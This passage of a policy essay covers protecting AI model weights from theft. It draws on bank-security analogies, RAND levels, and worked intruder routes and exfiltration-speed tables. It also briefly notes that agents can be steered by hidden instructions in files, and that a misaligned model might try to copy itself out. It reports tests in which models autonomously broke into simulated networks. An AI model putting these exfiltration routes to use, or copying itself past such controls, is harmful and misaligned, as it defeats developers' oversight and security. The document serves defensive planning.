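The fourth row is the hardest to apply to model weights. A bank's accounting system sends payment instructions with fixed fields that the messaging interface can check, but a researcher sends code, which can do whatever the machine permits. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight, which a program can call repeatedly to get all the weights.

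RAND suggests three ways for researchers to work with weights they cannot copy. They can use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's reply. They can run any code on a machine that limits how much output they receive. Or they can work freely in a sealed room, on computers with no outside connection, as long as no electronic device enters or leaves. The sealed room is similar to the small bank's dedicated PC behind a locked door, and both have the drawback that people have to go there.

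### One developer's design

A hypothetical developer has 3,000 employees, including 200 researchers who need to use its largest model and ten administrators who look after the machines. The model takes up one terabyte, a size that RAND says some leading models had already reached in 2024.

The developer divides its protected systems into two parts. The weight machines store and run the large model. The workbench is a group of servers where researchers write code, test it on small models and read their results. It never holds the large model's weights.

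Both parts use a separate directory with 210 personal accounts and no trust relationship with the corporate directory. This arrangement was the safest of the bank's four designs. Each person logs in with a password and a hardware key, a small device that staff issue in person. Lost keys are also replaced in person, because a corporate help desk that could replace them would give attackers another way in. The administrators of the network equipment and the cloud account use this directory as well.

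Only a few kinds of traffic can cross the boundaries:

| From | To | What may pass | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' office PCs | Workbench | Remote screen sessions | No large-model weights on the workbench |
| Workbench | Weight machines | Code that two people have signed, and training data | None on incoming data |
| Weight machines | Workbench | Scores, charts and sample text | 1 gigabyte a day in total |
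| Weight machines | Customers, through a gateway | The model's replies | 10 megabits a second in total |
| One data centre | Another | Encrypted drives with a copy of the weights | Approval by two custodians for each copy |

A researcher who wants to change how the model trains logs in to the workbench, writes the code and tries it on a small model. A colleague reads the code, and both sign it with their hardware keys. The weight machines check the two signatures and run the job under an identity that expires when the job ends. The researcher gets the results back on the workbench and never logs in to a machine that holds the weights.

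### An intruder with the corporate login system

An intruder who takes full control of the developer's single sign-on system can read the company's mail, chat and documents by posing as any employee, and may learn how the developer trains its models. The secure environment does little to prevent this. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that such know-how generally cannot be isolated as a single digital artifact, because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

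The intruder first tries to get the weights by logging in to the workbench with a researcher's corporate account. The workbench does not accept corporate logins, so the attempt fails and leaves a record. If the workbench had relied on single sign-on, the intruder could have registered their own hardware keys for two researchers, signed a program as both of them, and run it on the weight machines the same day.

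The intruder's next route is shared code. The developer keeps its general-purpose software in a repository that uses corporate logins, and most training jobs use code from it. The intruder adds a few lines to a program that loads training data and approves the change under another employee's name. This resembles a forged order from a bank's back office, because the harmful instruction arrives by a permitted route. The weight machines do not accept the repository's approval, so the code runs only if two researchers import it to the workbench and sign it. They might sign it if the change is small and they review only the code they wrote themselves, so the developer has to treat imported code as unreviewed, however many corporate approvals it has.

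The intruder can also take over researchers' office PCs and wait for them to open sessions. With one PC, the intruder can write a harmful job in that researcher's name but still needs a colleague's signature. With both PCs, the intruder can show each researcher harmless code while sending harmful code to the workbench, so both researchers approve the harmful job without knowing it. Giving signers a clean PC for reviewing and signing code would make this attack much harder, and a clean PC would protect the bank's approvers in the same way.

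If the harmful job does run, the separate directory offers no further protection. The program can read the weights, and what it can send out depends on the limits on outgoing data and on whether somebody notices. The alarms need a route that the intruder does not control, because the intruder can delete any that arrive in the security team's corporate mailbox.

### How long a copy takes to leave

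The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying one at 10 megabits a second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. At 10 gigabits a second, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that a model can still work well with only four bits per weight. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, this cuts the terabyte to 250 gigabytes. Part of a model may also be dangerous on its own, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

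| Speed | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 100 kilobits a second | 2.5 years | 3 months |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The last speed is RAND's example of a limit for a server on which researchers may run any code. At that speed, theft would be too slow to be practical. But RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota, for example 1 gigabyte a month with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would then need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but an intruder who could use all 50 accounts would need two months.

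A quota for each person works only if the login system is secure. If the corporate directory decides who has an account, an intruder who controls it can use every quota at once and perhaps create more. A limit on the connection itself applies regardless of who is logged in. This is a reason to have both a separate directory and a fixed limit, and to prevent anyone who controls the directory from changing the limit. Thiergart and colleagues go further and require hardware to enforce the limit.

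Data can also be copied out through a remote screen. A bank's jump server is fairly safe because it sends only pictures to the office PC, and a picture of a payment screen is not worth much. But a program can turn weights into pictures. An ordinary screen has about 2 million dots. If each is black or white and the picture changes ten times a second, the screen carries about 20 megabits a second, enough to copy a terabyte in four and a half days. The hypothetical developer avoids this by letting people see only the workbench. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, which has the same benefit.

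Replies to customers are harder to limit. The developer's gateway allows 10 megabits a second, enough for roughly 300,000 tokens (short pieces of words) each second. An intruder using the whole link could take 100 gigabytes in 22 hours, but customers would stop getting answers and somebody would notice. Using only a tenth of it would take about nine days, and the extra traffic might look like normal heavy use. A developer with more customers needs a faster link, though its model may be no larger. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and that otherwise a developer needs other controls.

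Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The two sides may have had different systems in mind, because a limit can be strict on a research cluster that returns a few charts a day but has to be loose on a service with millions of users. On such a service, the limit mainly gives the security team time. Anthropic similarly described its own limits as a way to make theft hard to finish before somebody detects it.

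### Where weights differ from payments

Other banks stopped or returned most of the money in the Bangladesh Bank theft, but stolen weights can't be recovered this way because the thieves can keep copies. They can also sell copies and run the model without the developer's safeguards. A bank can accept a small loss in exchange for convenience, as the small bank did with its daily limit, because stealing a tenth of the money does a tenth of the damage. With weights, a small fraction may be useless, while a somewhat larger one may be nearly as good as the whole.

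A boundary around model weights has to control outgoing traffic more strictly than a bank's does. The bank's firewall mainly keeps false instructions out, and SWIFT's guidelines generally allow logs and encrypted backups to leave. Allowing either to leave a weight environment would be dangerous. A backup contains the weights, so the developer has to protect it and its decryption key as strictly as the original. A program could hide data in the steady outgoing flow of logs, so logs have to count towards the limit on outgoing data.

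Two-person approval also covers less for weights than for payments. Each payment is a separate event that a second clerk can check. The machines that answer customers read the weights continuously, so nobody can approve each reading. The developer can require two people only for rarer events, such as copying the weights, changing the code that runs beside them or raising a limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting the secret needed for an action between people, so that nobody holds enough of it to act alone.

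The number of machines is another problem. SWIFT's v2022 guidelines let machines within a secure zone communicate freely, which is tolerable when there are only six. In an environment with thousands, an intruder who reaches the worst-maintained server should not be able to reach all the others, so the developer needs boundaries inside the environment, at least between research and the service for customers. If the developer rents space in several companies' data centres, each company's staff may have physical access to the machines. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chips themselves to keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip. They note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend partly on a separate processor for this.

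Experts also disagree about how many people should have access. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's own figures for SL3 are a compromise based on what people can do:

- up to 100 people may run any code they like with limited output
- up to 50 may work directly with the weights in an isolated network
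- up to 20 may make copies.

The hypothetical developer's 200 researchers exceed the first limit, so at least half of them would have to use reviewed functions. A bank with hundreds of operators has a similar problem, but its clerks are easier to restrict because they mostly do the same few tasks. Researchers often want to do something nobody has done before. RAND notes that much popular software for studying the inside of a model requires full access to the weights.

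Unlike the bank in 2016, an AI developer may have thousands of AI agents writing code and starting experiments faster than any human can review. Thiergart and colleagues propose running these experiments on the outer network, away from the weight enclaves, in confined machines with few permissions. Their draft also treats a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider that might try to copy itself out, but leaves specific measures against this to later versions.

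The secure zone's rules on accounts still suggest a few precautions. Each agent should have its own account, valid only for one job, so that the log shows which agent did what. It should not use the account of the researcher who started it, because that would give it rights the job does not need. Agents should also not count as the second signer. Two clerks rarely make the same mistake at once, but two agents running the same model may both accept the same cleverly worded instruction hidden in a file.

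### What the hacking test adds

AI models are also becoming more capable intruders. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models, without human help, broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Both succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The network had stronger security controls than the institute's first one, and the testers had not planted a way in. In April, the institute reported that the best model had completed the first network, which was weakly defended, in only 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the new network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

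The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The absence of defenders probably matters most. A real developer would have staff watching for failed logins and unusual traffic, and a model that tries many routes quickly generates a lot of both. It is less reassuring that the safeguards were off, because a thief who had already stolen one model's weights could run it without any.

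Irregular, a company that tests models for such abilities, also found limits in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In Irregular's tests against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's NCSC responded to the institute's result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The result strengthens the case against relying on the corporate directory to protect model weights, since an intruder might take it over in hours instead of months. It does not show how well a separate directory would resist attack, because the institute tested the models on one network without comparing designs.

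The effectiveness of a limit on outgoing data depends less on the attacker's skill. A model that breaks in within five hours still needs nine days to send out a terabyte at 10 megabits a second, unless it finds a way to raise the limit or another way out. The developer therefore has most of those nine days to notice the theft. At 10 gigabits a second, the same transfer would take about 13 minutes.

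### Who could require an attestation?

SWIFT can demand an attestation because banks need its network. Banks also have a reason to look at one another's results, since a forged order from a careless bank can cause trouble for the bank that pays it. AI developers share no such network and do not act on one another's messages. If thieves copy one developer's weights, its competitors lose little and may gain.

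Customers could ask for an attestation before they buy. Large customers already ask suppliers about security, but they care most about their own data, which a stolen model does not necessarily expose. Cloud companies and chip makers are closer to SWIFT's position because developers cannot work without them. A cloud company could require a separate login system for any customer that stores a large model on its machines. But some of these companies develop models themselves and would be setting rules for rivals. A developer could also switch to a less demanding supplier, whereas banks have no comparable alternative to SWIFT.

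*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies don't have enough reason to pay for SL5 themselves, because each added layer of security costs more and much of the benefit goes to society, and that only governments have the authority and capabilities SL5 requires. The argument about incentives also applies at lower security levels. A bank that loses $81 million bears most of the loss itself, but the people harmed by a stolen model might never have dealt with its developer.

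In the United States, the closest equivalent to an independent assessment is a set of promises to the White House. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in early December 2026 to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

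These audits differ from SWIFT's assessments. The AI companies' promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SWIFT's assessors check every bank against a published list, so a reader knows what "compliant" means. The AI companies have promised internal standards, which may differ between companies.

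The controls in the White House statement also differ in subject from an attestation on weights, which concerns who can copy a model. They address the model's behavior, and are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The two subjects overlap when a model might copy itself, but an auditor could check the behavioral controls thoroughly and never ask which directory's accounts have access to the weight environment.

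The government's task force could extend the audits to cover model weights. In October it told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Adding a few questions about weights would take little extra work once the auditors are in place. Without a legal duty to answer, however, a company could withhold answers it disliked.

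### What a useful attestation would state

An attestation that a developer "protects its weights in line with good practice" would tell a reader almost nothing. Better statements are narrow enough for an assessor to prove them wrong. The hypothetical developer could attest to these:

| Question | The developer's answer | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Where are complete copies of the weights? | In two data centres and one encrypted backup | Search the company's storage, and compare the result with the record of approved copies |
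| Which login systems can admit someone? | Only the environment's own directory | Inspect the settings, and try working corporate accounts on every entrance, including the cloud account |
| Who can copy the weights? | Six custodians, any two of them together | Ask one custodian to try alone |
| What can AI agents do? | Write jobs for the outer workbench, but not sign them | Submit a job that only agents have signed |
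| How fast can data leave by all routes together? | About 10 megabits a second, or 22 hours for 100 gigabytes | Try to send out a dummy file of that size |
| When was any of this untrue in the past year? | For 12 days in May, after a network repair | Compare the answer with the record of changes |

Trying to extract a large dummy file is the most valuable of these checks because it may reveal a route that the developer doesn't know about and that a list of firewall rules wouldn't show. RAND includes attempts to extract the weights among its measures for SL4, and the government standard that Thiergart and colleagues build on calls for regular tests of this kind.

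The last question addresses a weakness in SWIFT's scheme, which let the small bank truthfully attest to full compliance soon after a six-month gap in compliance. That is tolerable when the bank would discover a theft the next morning. But a thief who copied weights during such a gap would still have them afterwards, and the developer might not know. An attestation on weights therefore has to cover the whole year, and any gap should prompt a search for signs that someone exploited it.

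Publishing all these answers would help attackers by revealing details such as the exact outgoing limit and the number of custodians. As a compromise based on SWIFT's arrangement, a developer could publish whether it meets each requirement, who checked and when, and give the figures only to the government and to the companies that host its machines. The developer would also have to report major changes during the year, because it may move its weights to a new data centre long before the next assessment.
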